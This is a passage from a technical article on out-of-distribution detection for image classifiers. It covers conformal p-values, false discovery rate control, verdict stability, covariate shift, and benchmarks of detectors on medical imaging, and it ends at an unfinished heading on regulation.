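Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 ID inputs and some outliers. It accepts 700 ID inputs that it labels correctly, 60 that it mislabels, and 140 outliers. Precision is 700/900, or 78%, recall is 70%, and F1 is 1,400/1,900, or 74%. Accepting an outlier lowers F1 as much as accepting a mislabelled input. DS-F1 (double-scoring F1) is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds.

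DS-F1 can never be lower than the best F1 from either score alone, because setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves a one-score system. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative. For an ImageNet transformer, adding the best OOD score to the MSP raised F1 from 70.6% to 70.7% with near-OOD outliers and from 79.1% to 79.6% with far-OOD outliers. A companion metric, DS-AURC, averages the share of wrong answers among accepted inputs over all levels of acceptance. It improved more, by up to 6% for near-OOD and 21% for far-OOD outliers. Both metrics use the best thresholds for the test data, which a developer would not know.

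Li, Sha and colleagues tested whether thresholds chosen on one set of outliers work on another. They chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, then tested it with handwritten digits as outliers. With the MSP as the confidence score and ReAct as the OOD score, the F1 was 26.0%. That was about one point higher than with ReAct alone (24.9%), but about six points lower than with the best possible thresholds for the digits (31.9%). The MSP threshold chosen on CIFAR-10 was 0.93, while the best one for the digits was 0.37.

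### Would the verdict survive a different reference set?

A detector's answer about a single input can also depend on chance, because the detector learns what is familiar from a limited set of reference images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measure how much a score would change with a different set:

1. Draw a new reference set at random from the old one, with replacement, keeping the number of images in each class the same.
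2. Recompute the detector and score the same input again.
3. Repeat 200 times. The standard deviation of the scores is the input's verdict instability, $T$.

Their detector is simple. It measures the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean and adds a penalty for inputs unusually close to the mean of all the data. For this detector they derive an approximate formula:

$$T(x) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma(u)^2}{n_c} + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}[\text{penalty}]}$$

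Here $n_c$ is the number of reference images in the nearest class $c$, $u$ is the direction from that class's mean to the input, $\sigma(u)$ is the class's standard deviation along that direction, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In some datasets, the penalty is zero for most inputs. The first term comes from the standard error of a mean, which is $\sigma/\sqrt{n_c}$ for $n_c$ images. Only movement of the mean towards or away from the input has much effect on the distance. If the input is 10 units away, a sideways shift of 0.2 changes the distance by only 0.002.

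Suppose a class has 100 reference images, with standard deviations of 2 in one dimension and 0.5 in the other. An input that lies along the first dimension has an instability of 2/10 = 0.2, and one along the second has 0.05. If both scores are 0.3 from the threshold and vary normally, the first decision would flip in about 7% of reference sets and the second in about one in a billion.

The formula has no fitted constants, yet its predictions explained 82% to 97% of the variation in measured instability across four datasets. One of them, DermaMNIST, contains skin-lesion photographs, with 80 to 4,693 reference images per class. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, the share explained fell from 92% to 28%. For classes with equal spread, a verdict based on 80 images is 7.7 times as unstable as one based on 4,693.

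They then tested what happens when a system abstains on the inputs that a score rates as least certain. The table shows the average instability of the verdicts it keeps, averaged over abstention rates from zero to half and compared with abstaining at random. Positive figures are worse than random:

| Score used to abstain | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nearest-neighbour distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
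| Local dimensionality | −5.6% | −6.8% | −19.7% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| MSP | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

Abstaining on inputs with a large Mahalanobis distance is worse than abstaining at random because it discards the most reproducible verdicts. Most of the variation within a class is in a few directions, whereas an outlier's deviation from the class mean is spread over many directions, most of which have little within-class variation. Far outliers therefore have a small $\sigma(u)$ and very stable verdicts. Energy and the MSP behave similarly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On DermaMNIST, the logits also reflect how common each class is, so these scores tend to flag inputs from rare classes, whose verdicts are unstable.

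"Worse than random" here refers only to reproducibility, since a stable verdict can be wrong. When Lee and Kang instead judged abstention by the classifier's mistakes on ID images, the ranking of the scores almost exactly reversed. They also measured instability only for their own simple detector, so the table doesn't show how much an energy or MSP verdict would change with new reference data.

More reference images make every verdict more stable but do not move any score across the level of random guessing. A system can instead refer its least stable verdicts to a person by dividing each score's distance from the threshold by $T$ and picking the inputs with the smallest results. The formula gives $T$ from the reference set alone, without any outliers.

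## Can the rate of false alarms be guaranteed?

A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of held-out ID images should wrongly flag about 5% of new ones. The true rate could be higher because the held-out images are only a sample, and even at exactly 5%, most flags are false alarms when outliers are rare. Conformal inference, a branch of statistics that turns any score into a test with a known error rate, addresses both problems. It works for any network, but only if new ID inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

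### From a score to a p-value

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start by setting aside $n$ ID inputs that the detector did not train on, called the calibration set. They score each one with the detector. For a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$, where a low score means unfamiliar, the conformal p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

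The numerator of the p-value is one plus the number of calibration inputs that look at least as unfamiliar as $x$. If three of 99 calibration images score as low as the new one or lower, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 99) = 0.04.

Suppose the new input is ID and exchangeable with the $n$ calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. With 99 calibration inputs and no tied scores, the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls among the lowest four with probability 4%. In general, the p-value of an ID input is at most $t$ with probability at most $t$, so flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This holds for any score, including an MSP or a Mahalanobis distance.

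The "one plus" counts the new input. Without it, an input that scores below all 99 calibration scores would have a p-value of zero, although one ID input in 100 scores that low by chance. The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because a network usually gives its training images higher scores than new ones. If training images were used for calibration, the p-values of new ID images would be too low.

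A p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean that the input has a 4% chance of being ID, because that chance also depends on how common outliers are.

### Testing many inputs at once

When outliers are rare, a developer may prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged inputs that are in fact ID. The standard method is the procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995:

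1. Compute the p-values of all $m$ inputs and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Give the $k$-th smallest the limit $\alpha k/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target FDR.
3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

Here is the procedure for five inputs and a target of 10%:

| $k$ | p-value | Limit ($0.1 \times k/5$) | Within the limit? |
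|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | No |

The largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so the procedure flags three inputs. Only this $k$ matters, so if the first three p-values were 0.03, 0.035 and 0.05, the procedure would still flag all three, although 0.03 is over the first limit.

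The limits make sense if we count the expected false alarms. When the procedure flags $k$ inputs, its cut-off is $\alpha k/m$. At most $m$ inputs are ID, and each has a p-value below a given cut-off of that size with probability at most $\alpha k/m$. So we expect at most $\alpha k$ false alarms among the $k$ flags, a share of $\alpha$. (The procedure chooses the cut-off after seeing the p-values, so a proof needs more care.)

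If 90% of the inputs are ID, the FDR is at most 90% of the 10% target, or 9%. If all of them are ID, every flag is false, so the FDR is the probability of raising any flag, which the procedure keeps to at most 10% for the whole batch.

### How much calibration data this takes

The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which an input gets when it scores below the entire calibration set. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains one outlier, and the target is 10%. To flag only that outlier, the procedure needs a p-value of at most $0.1 \times 1/1{,}000 = 0.0001$. So the calibration set must have $n \ge 9{,}999$ inputs, however good the detector is.

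Several outliers in the same batch make this easier, because the limit rises with $k$. With 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 new inputs, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. As a general rule, *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) recommends a calibration set larger than $m/\alpha$ when the number of flags is unknown in advance, and allows a smaller one when many flags are likely.

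Small datasets often have too few calibration records for the procedure to flag anything. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) reports tests on a medical dataset with 106 calibration records and 56 test records, of which about three were anomalies. The selected detectors had AUROCs of about 99%, but the procedure flagged nothing in any of 20 trials. The smallest possible p-value was 1/107, or 0.0093, while the limit was 0.0054 for three flags and did not reach 0.0093 until the sixth. The procedure therefore had to flag at least six records or none, so it could not flag the three or so anomalies without also flagging normal records.

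### One calibration set for every test

All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually typical images by chance, every new input looks unfamiliar by comparison, and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between the p-values of two ID inputs is exactly $1/(n+2)$ for $n$ calibration inputs, or about 0.001 when $n$ is 1,000.

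Even this dependence between p-values is enough to invalidate some statistical methods. Fisher's test combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, and it assumes the p-values are independent. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a Fisher's test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that it does so under a certain positive dependence, which roughly means that a larger p-value for one ID input makes larger p-values for the others more likely. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values are dependent in this way. They also proved that the procedure controls the FDR with Storey's correction, which estimates the share of ID inputs from the p-values and uses a less strict target when that share is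 low.

### Average guarantees and the calibration set in hand

So far the guarantees are averages over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. A developer usually has one set and keeps using it, and that set may be an unlucky one. For a cut-off $\alpha$ and continuous scores, the false-alarm rate that a particular calibration set produces follows a known distribution:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

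With 100 calibration inputs and a cut-off of 10%, slightly more than 5% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 15%. For $n$ calibration inputs and a cut-off of $\alpha$, the relative spread of the false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so stricter cut-offs need more data. With 1,600 inputs and a cut-off of 1%, about 3% of calibration sets still give a rate above 1.5%.

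Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the predicted distribution of false-alarm rates on real images. They split about 530,000 house-number pictures into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured the false-alarm rate of each set on the remaining pictures. At a cut-off of 10%, the 53 rates scattered around 10% almost exactly as predicted by the formula, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

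A developer can get a guarantee for a single calibration set by using a stricter cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 calibration images, flagging images with p-values up to 0.041 instead of 0.05 keeps the rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

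The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't use a fixed cut-off, so it needs p-values that are reliable at every cut-off at once. Bates and colleagues get them by raising each p-value. With 1,000 calibration inputs and $\delta = 10\%$, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to 0.0046. The adjusted p-values are independent once the calibration set is fixed, so they work with any standard procedure, including Fisher's test.

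They compared plain and adjusted p-values on standard anomaly-detection datasets, using an isolation forest (a detector built from random decision trees) and a target FDR of 20%. The middle columns give the FDR that one calibration set in ten exceeded:

| Dataset | FDR, plain | FDR, adjusted | Outliers caught, plain | Outliers caught, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
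| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The adjustment needed for the stronger guarantee removes almost no detections when the detector separates outliers well, as on Shuttle, but it removes most of the few detections made when separation is poor. Whether to use it depends on how much more harm an FDR of 27% would do than one of 20%.

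The same correction applies to benchmark results, because their false-alarm rates also come from a finite sample. Novello and colleagues recomputed the AUROCs of 18 detectors on OpenOOD to be 99% sure of not underestimating the false-alarm rates. This lowered most of the AUROCs by one to two points. For example, the MSP's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.7% to 86.6%. Researchers often claim an improvement over earlier detectors based on a smaller difference.

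Even for a fixed calibration set, the FDR is an average over batches, so the share of false flags in one batch can be far above it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the actual share that hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so a developer can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

### Useless scores and learned scores

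The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. If a detector ignored its input and returned a random number, outliers and ID inputs would have the same distribution of p-values. At a target of 10%, the procedure would then flag nothing in at least 90% of batches. Its FDR would be within the target, but it would miss almost every outlier. The ALOI row in the table is a real example. Conformal inference doesn't guarantee a limit on missed outliers, and the learnability theorems rule out such a guarantee unless we make assumptions about the outliers.

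Better detection therefore has to come from a better score. An isolation forest trained only on ID data can't know in which direction the outliers differ. AdaDetect, the method of Marandon and colleagues, learns this from the test batch itself:

1. Split the ID data into two parts.
2. Mix the second part with the unlabelled test inputs.
3. Train a classifier to tell the first part from the mixture.
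4. Use the classifier's probability that an input belongs to the mixture as the score, with high values counting as unfamiliar.
5. Compute p-values with the second part as the calibration set, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

Outliers occur only in the mixture of calibration and test inputs, so a good classifier gives them high scores. The p-values remain valid because the classifier receives the calibration and test inputs in one pool with the same label, so it can't treat them differently. Marandon and colleagues also prove that the ideal score is the ratio of outlier density to ID density, or any increasing function of it. A density model of ID data alone can't provide this ratio.

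They tested the method on batches of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them outliers, with 5,000 ID examples and a target FDR of 10%. The table gives the share of outliers caught:

| Dataset | Isolation forest, ID data only | AdaDetect with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% |
| Network intrusions | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits (4 against 9) | 0% | 3% |

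The average false discovery rate (FDR) was at or below 10% in every cell. On the digits, AdaDetect with a convolutional network, which suits images much better than a random forest, caught 93% of the 9s with an FDR of 9%. A convolutional network trained only on 4s caught 3% of the 9s. A badly chosen classifier makes fewer detections but doesn't raise the FDR above its target.

AdaDetect has to train a new classifier for each batch, and the batch must contain enough outliers for the classifier to learn from. It is therefore better suited to screening a large archive once than to checking each camera frame as it arrives.

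Side information such as time can also help, because attacks on a computer network, for example, may cluster at certain hours. But a method that simply favours those hours treats test inputs differently from calibration inputs, which can invalidate the guarantee. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by pairing each test input with a spare ID input and giving both the same weight for time, place or group. If the test input is ID, both members of the pair then have the same chance of looking more unfamiliar. At a given cut-off, the method counts the pairs in which the test input looks more unfamiliar and those in which the spare input does. If there are 30 of the first and 2 of the second, the estimated FDR is $(1+2)/30$, or 10%. The method needs one extra ID input for every test input.

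### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

Exchangeability fails under covariate shift, even when the shift doesn't harm the classifier. Suppose a detector calibrated on daytime photographs has a false-alarm rate of 5% on them. If 30% of night-time photographs of the same classes score below its threshold, its false-alarm rate at night is 30%. The procedure may then raise hundreds of false alarms on a night-time batch that contains no outliers. A change in the mix of classes can also raise the false-alarm rate, because the rate differs between classes. The full-spectrum tests suggest that the problem is common.

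If only the distribution of ID inputs has changed, weights can correct for it. Let $w(x)$ be the density of ID inputs like $x$ under the new conditions, divided by their density in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s(X_i) \le s(x)} w(X_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)}$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose the calibration set has 900 daytime and 100 night-time photographs, and about half of the new photographs were taken at night. Each night-time photograph then needs about ten times the weight of a daytime one. The smallest possible p-value for a new night-time photograph rises from 0.001 to $10/(10 + 900 + 1{,}000)$, or 0.0052. A common measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, falls from 1,000 to 331. If the calibration set had no night-time photographs, no choice of weights could correct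 for the shift.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured how weighting affects detection on nine datasets, with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 10%. On one with 178 calibration records, the ordinary procedure caught 28% of anomalies and the weighted one caught none. When they smoothed the weighted calibration scores into a continuous curve, so that p-values have no fixed minimum, the weighted procedure caught 35%. The smoothed p-values are valid only in the limit of large calibration sets, but the measured FDR was below 10% on eight datasets and 11.2% on the ninth. Hennhöfer and Preisach split their datasets at random, so their tests give little evidence of how well weighting corrects a real shift. In practice the weights must also be estimated, using a classifier trained to distinguish the calibration data from the new inputs.

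Weighting also weakens the case for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence its guarantee relies on. The FDR stayed under control in experiments, but nobody knew whether it always would until Lim (2026) constructed counterexamples in *Almost Controlled*. In one, with 80 calibration inputs, 8 test inputs and a target of 10%, the FDR is 11.4%. This counterexample requires extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest.

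Lim also proved a bound on the excess, which relative to the target is of order $\sqrt{Bm/(n\alpha)}$, where $B$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With $m = 8$ test inputs, $n = 10{,}000$ calibration inputs, $B = 10$ and a target of $\alpha = 10\%$, the bound allows an FDR of 19%, while the worst cases Lim found by search would give about 10.5%. For a developer with moderate weights and plenty of calibration data, the violation is probably too small to matter. A developer who needs a proof can use Jin and Candès's weighted conformalized selection, which keeps the FDR at or below the target when the weights are correct.

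### Inputs that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, while a deployed system often has to decide on each input as it arrives. A fixed cut-off still limits the probability of a false alarm on each input, but over a long stream some false alarms are nearly certain.

To test whether a stream as a whole has shifted, a system can bet that its conformal p-values will be low. On unshifted data, suitably randomised conformal p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each p-value below 0.5, and halves it after each one above. This bet is fair on unshifted data, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, where the system raises an alarm. Eight low p-values at the start of the stream would take it to 25.6 and trigger the alarm. The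 detector in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a bet of this kind, called a conformal martingale, and its chance of raising even one false alarm on an unshifted stream is at most $\alpha$. An alarm is evidence that the data have changed, but it doesn't identify which inputs are outliers or whether the change matters.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) gives a rule for adjusting the threshold for flagging individual inputs when someone checks every flag. Each false alarm tightens the threshold by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$, and each correct flag loosens it by $\gamma\alpha$, where $\gamma$ is a step size and $\alpha$ is the target share of flags that are false. At a target of 10%, one false alarm tightens the threshold as much as nine correct flags loosen it, so the threshold settles where about one flag in ten is false. Accepted inputs provide no feedback unless someone checks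 those too.

Streaming data often come in groups. Frames from the same video, for example, are more alike than frames from different videos, so treating each frame as an independent draw overstates the evidence. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (2026) simulated grouped data over 100 arrivals and found that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to the pooled data, exceeded its target false discovery rate. A rule that combined evidence within and between groups stayed below the target and still had high power.

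## How well does detection work in medical imaging?

The guarantees of conformal inference need new inputs that resemble the calibration data, and hospitals often break that condition. A model that reads medical images can receive several kinds of unfamiliar input:

- an image of the wrong body part or from the wrong type of scan;
- an image from a new scanner or hospital;
- a poor image, such as a blurred or badly positioned one;
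- an image of a disease that was absent from the training data.

A model for brain scans should reject a chest X-ray. When it receives a brain scan from a new machine, the best outcome is a correct diagnosis, because the patient's disease doesn't depend on which machine took the picture. A detector should flag scans from the new machine only if the model is less accurate on them. If it flags every one, the model is useless at a hospital that uses the new machine.

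A disease absent from the training data is the hardest kind of out-of-distribution input to detect. The scan shows the expected organ and comes from the usual machine, and it may differ from a training scan only in a small patch of tissue. Training on other diseases does little to make a network learn features for that patch.

### What happens at a new hospital

A model's accuracy often drops when it is used in a new setting. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a system's F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a general hospital, where the scanners and patients were different. Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4% of the training data and 27.9% of X-rays at the hospital. If precision and recall had both been 0.831 at the training proportion, the lower proportion alone would reduce F1 to about 0.74, which is about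 half of the drop. Many of the missed cases had rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images.

A detector can flag images from a new centre without making the model safe to use there. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, networks trained on slides from a single centre had an AUROC of 100% on that centre's slides, but only 63% to 69% on slides from other centres, which stain tissue differently. The detector ran each network repeatedly with random units switched off and measured how much the answers varied. At one threshold, it rejected at most 10% of the predictions on the centre's own slides and more than half of those on outside slides. Up to half of the outside predictions were still accepted, even though the networks performed not far above chance on outside slides.

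*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a retrospective test in two countries, also found that accuracy varied between centres, though its design did not allow the cause to be identified. This finding supports testing such a system at each site to check directly whether it is still accurate there.

### Images of the wrong kind

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how slit-lamp views of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can accidentally end up in systems meant for photographs of the retina. Without a check for such images, these systems still give a probability of disease.

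Images that look very different from a model's training data are usually easy to detect. The input check in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) classified 99 of 100 images correctly, with one false alarm. Half of the images were brain MRI scans, and the rest were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. But the test had no brain CT scans, ultrasound images or damaged MRI slices, which would have been harder to classify.

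In a more realistic test of TRUECAM, a system for diagnosing lung cancer from tissue slides, the outliers were 698 slides from 631 patients with cancers of other organs, according to the preprint of *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*. The detector averages the maximum softmax probability over the small tiles that make up a slide. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports that it reached an AUROC of 96% with a network designed to express uncertainty. At a threshold where 90% of flags were correct, it caught 92% of the outliers. With an ordinary network, no threshold made 90% of flags correct.

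### A benchmark across medical fields

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets. They trained three classifiers: one recognises dividing cells in tumour slides, one names instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people. The table compares the average near-OOD AUROC over the three tasks with the ResNet-50 results on ImageNet from OpenOOD v1.5:

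| Detector | Medical images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 48.8% | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 58.7% | 77.4% |
| ASH | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 63.9% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| ViM | 80.7% | 72.1% |

The ranking of detectors on medical images is almost the reverse of their ranking on ImageNet. Detectors that use the classifier's output perform near chance there, and the Mahalanobis distance, the worst of the eight on ImageNet, is the second best. Gutbrod and colleagues leave the precise reasons open, but suggest that medical images vary less and that a network with few classes has a more compact feature space, which suits distance scores. Pixel brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in two of their datasets and 0.23 in ImageNet.

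The surgical videos show how output scores fail. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar instrument a "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to unknown instruments in robotic kidney operations on pigs. The features of these unknown instruments clustered near the grasper class, probably because the instruments didn't clearly belong to any other class.

Even ViM had an average FPR@95 of 49% on the near outliers. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table splits the AUROC for two of them. (The brain column for a new scanner also includes a different type of MRI scan.)

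| Detector | Tumour slides, new scanner | Tumour slides, new tumour type | Brain MRI, new scanner | Brain, new disease or CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.4% | 55.9% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 62.7% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 58.6% | 63.2% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.2% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

Each feature-based detector flags images from a new scanner about as easily as images of a new disease, so a clinician can't tell from a flag which of the two caused it.

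The all-layers detector looks excellent, but much of its success seems to come from differences between scanners. Most of the slides with new tumour types also came from other laboratories and machines. The detector did much worse on a group that differed from the training slides only in tumour type than on slides that also differed in species, scanner and laboratory, which it separated almost perfectly. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the equipment. The test also favoured the detector, because Gutbrod and colleagues set its weights using validation images from the same outlier collections.

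Other work also found that much of the signal comes from the appearance of a scan. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, cited by Gutbrod and colleagues, found that simple scores based on the brightness of the input did about as well as scores from deep layers. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for survival prediction models, found that differences in how hospitals acquire scans shift the models' output confidence.

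Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag images from new scanners. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a network to cope with a new machine, so detecting the change can matter more than improving the network. Full-spectrum evaluation instead expects detectors to accept such images. The better policy again depends on how accurately the classifier handles them.

### Which layer to measure

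In the ViM tests on natural images, lower layers made the Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting outliers. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) found the opposite on chest X-rays in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They measured the distance after every operation in a ResNet-18 trained to detect fluid around the lungs. One test used training scans without implanted devices and outliers with pacemakers. The other used training scans only from men and outliers from women.

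| Outliers | MSP | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | 58.4% | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| Women | 57.0% | 55.6% | 72.2% |

The best layer differed between the two tests. It also differed between artificial marks. Detection of grey squares and of white rings peaked at different depths, and the weights that suited one mark harmed detection of the other. Anyone choosing a layer in advance would need to know what the outliers will look like.

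Anthony and Kamnitsas propose running a separate detector on each of four parts of the network and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. With pacemaker scans and scans of women together as the outliers, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of in-distribution scans and outliers judged correctly) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for a single weighted sum. They chose the thresholds using the outliers, so 71.4% is an upper limit. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms, since four detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of scans will together wrongly flag between 5% and 20%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

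Neither a pacemaker nor the patient's sex changes whether there is fluid around the lungs. If a classifier trained only on men's X-rays still reads women's correctly, a perfect out-of-distribution detector would needlessly reject the X-rays of about half of all patients. It would be better to add women to the training data.

### Networks that learn to ignore the source

Developers sometimes train a network to ignore where an image came from, so that it works at several hospitals. They train a second classifier to predict the source from the network's features, and train the network to make that prediction fail. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, audited detectors on 13 skin-lesion networks trained this way. The ID images came from a standard research collection, and the outliers were clinical smartphone photographs, whose source the networks had learned to obscure.

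The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 40%, so it usually rated the phone photographs as more familiar than the ID images. Cosine distance, nearest neighbours, energy, ViM and a density estimate averaged between 39% and 45%. Yet simple classifiers that Tran trained on the same features, using examples from both sources, could tell the sources apart with an AUROC of 72% to 81%. The features still contained the difference, but in directions that the detectors didn't weight enough. (Skin images have a further difficulty, since rare diseases supply few reference images, and this made verdicts unstable in Lee and Kang's tests.)

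The finding applies to networks that have learned to hide this shift. On one ordinary ResNet-50, the distance scores averaged 83%. That network was also much larger and was trained differently, so the comparison can't show that hiding the shift alone caused the failure.

A low AUROC is a problem here only if the networks diagnose the phone photographs poorly, because the training has then stopped the detector from flagging images that it should flag. Tran's audit tested detection but not diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether this happened. A developer who uses this kind of training should test the detector on images from the source that the training makes hard to detect, or identify the source another way, such as from the file's metadata.

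### False alarms from a deployed model

Evidence from real use is scarce. The closest is *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, a retrospective study by Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026). Their model, already in use at a cancer centre in Houston, outlines the liver on CT scans. They tested detectors on 400 scans from the centre's database and 100 from 69 outside sites in seven countries. Three readers scored each outline from 1 to 5, and an outline counted as a failure if most readers thought it needed major editing.

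This test checks whether the model failed, not whether the scan was OOD. The failures came mostly from unusual anatomy and disease, such as an enlarged left lobe, many cysts or widespread tumours.

The best detector used the five networks that already produce each outline together. It compares their outlines in pairs and measures what share of the surface points agree to within 2 millimetres. Low agreement raises a flag. The table gives the number of failures each detector caught and the approximate number of good outlines it wrongly flagged:

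| Detector | Internal scans: failures caught | Internal scans: false alarms | Outside scans: failures caught | Outside scans: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7 of 13 | 77 | 2 of 5 | 46 |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 58 | 0 of 5 | 38 |
| Surface agreement | 13 of 13 | 46 | 5 of 5 | 22 |

On the internal scans, surface agreement flagged all 13 failed outlines, but also about 46 (12%) of the 387 good ones. A clinician would therefore check 59 outlines instead of 400 to find every failure, and 22% of the flags would be right. With the MSP, the clinician would check 84 outlines and find seven of the 13 failures.

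The same threshold produced a false-alarm rate of 23% on the outside scans, almost twice the 12% on the inside scans. The model was no worse on the outside scans, where readers' scores averaged 4.49, compared with 4.47 inside. The extra false alarms came from flagging an unfamiliar source even though the model's answers were still correct.

Catching all 13 failures is weak evidence because the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate extends down to about 75%. The number of false alarms also depends on who judges the outlines. One radiologist would have failed 10% of the internal outlines, while the majority vote failed 3%, so some of the 46 false alarms might have been useful to that radiologist.

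No clinician acted on these flags, so the study can't show whether clinicians would keep checking carefully when most flags are wrong. Trials that give clinicians a detector's flags during routine care are hard to find, and Bennett and colleagues describe direct assessments of failure detection as rare.

### Checks that need no learned detector

Much of the filtering can happen before an image reaches the network. Bennett and colleagues' search for liver scans returned 17,911 scans from 919 patients. They kept those whose stored description named the liver, then removed scans that were non-diagnostic, had the wrong orientation or showed only part of the liver. This left 1,890 scans, about a tenth, from 892 patients. A deployed system can apply similar rules, such as accepting only scans from scanner models on which its maker has tested it. Each refusal has a clear reason, but the rules depend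 on correct labels in the file and can't detect an unexpected disease.

Image quality needs its own check. Chest X-rays often fail because of poor positioning, for example when a shoulder blade covers part of the lung. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* notes that rejected images can delay care, raise costs and expose patients to more radiation. A false alarm from a quality check may therefore lead to a second X-ray for the patient, whereas one from the liver detector takes up some of a clinician's time. Radiographers and radiologists also don't always agree on which images are good enough, so the standard for the check is uncertain.

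### What regulators ask for

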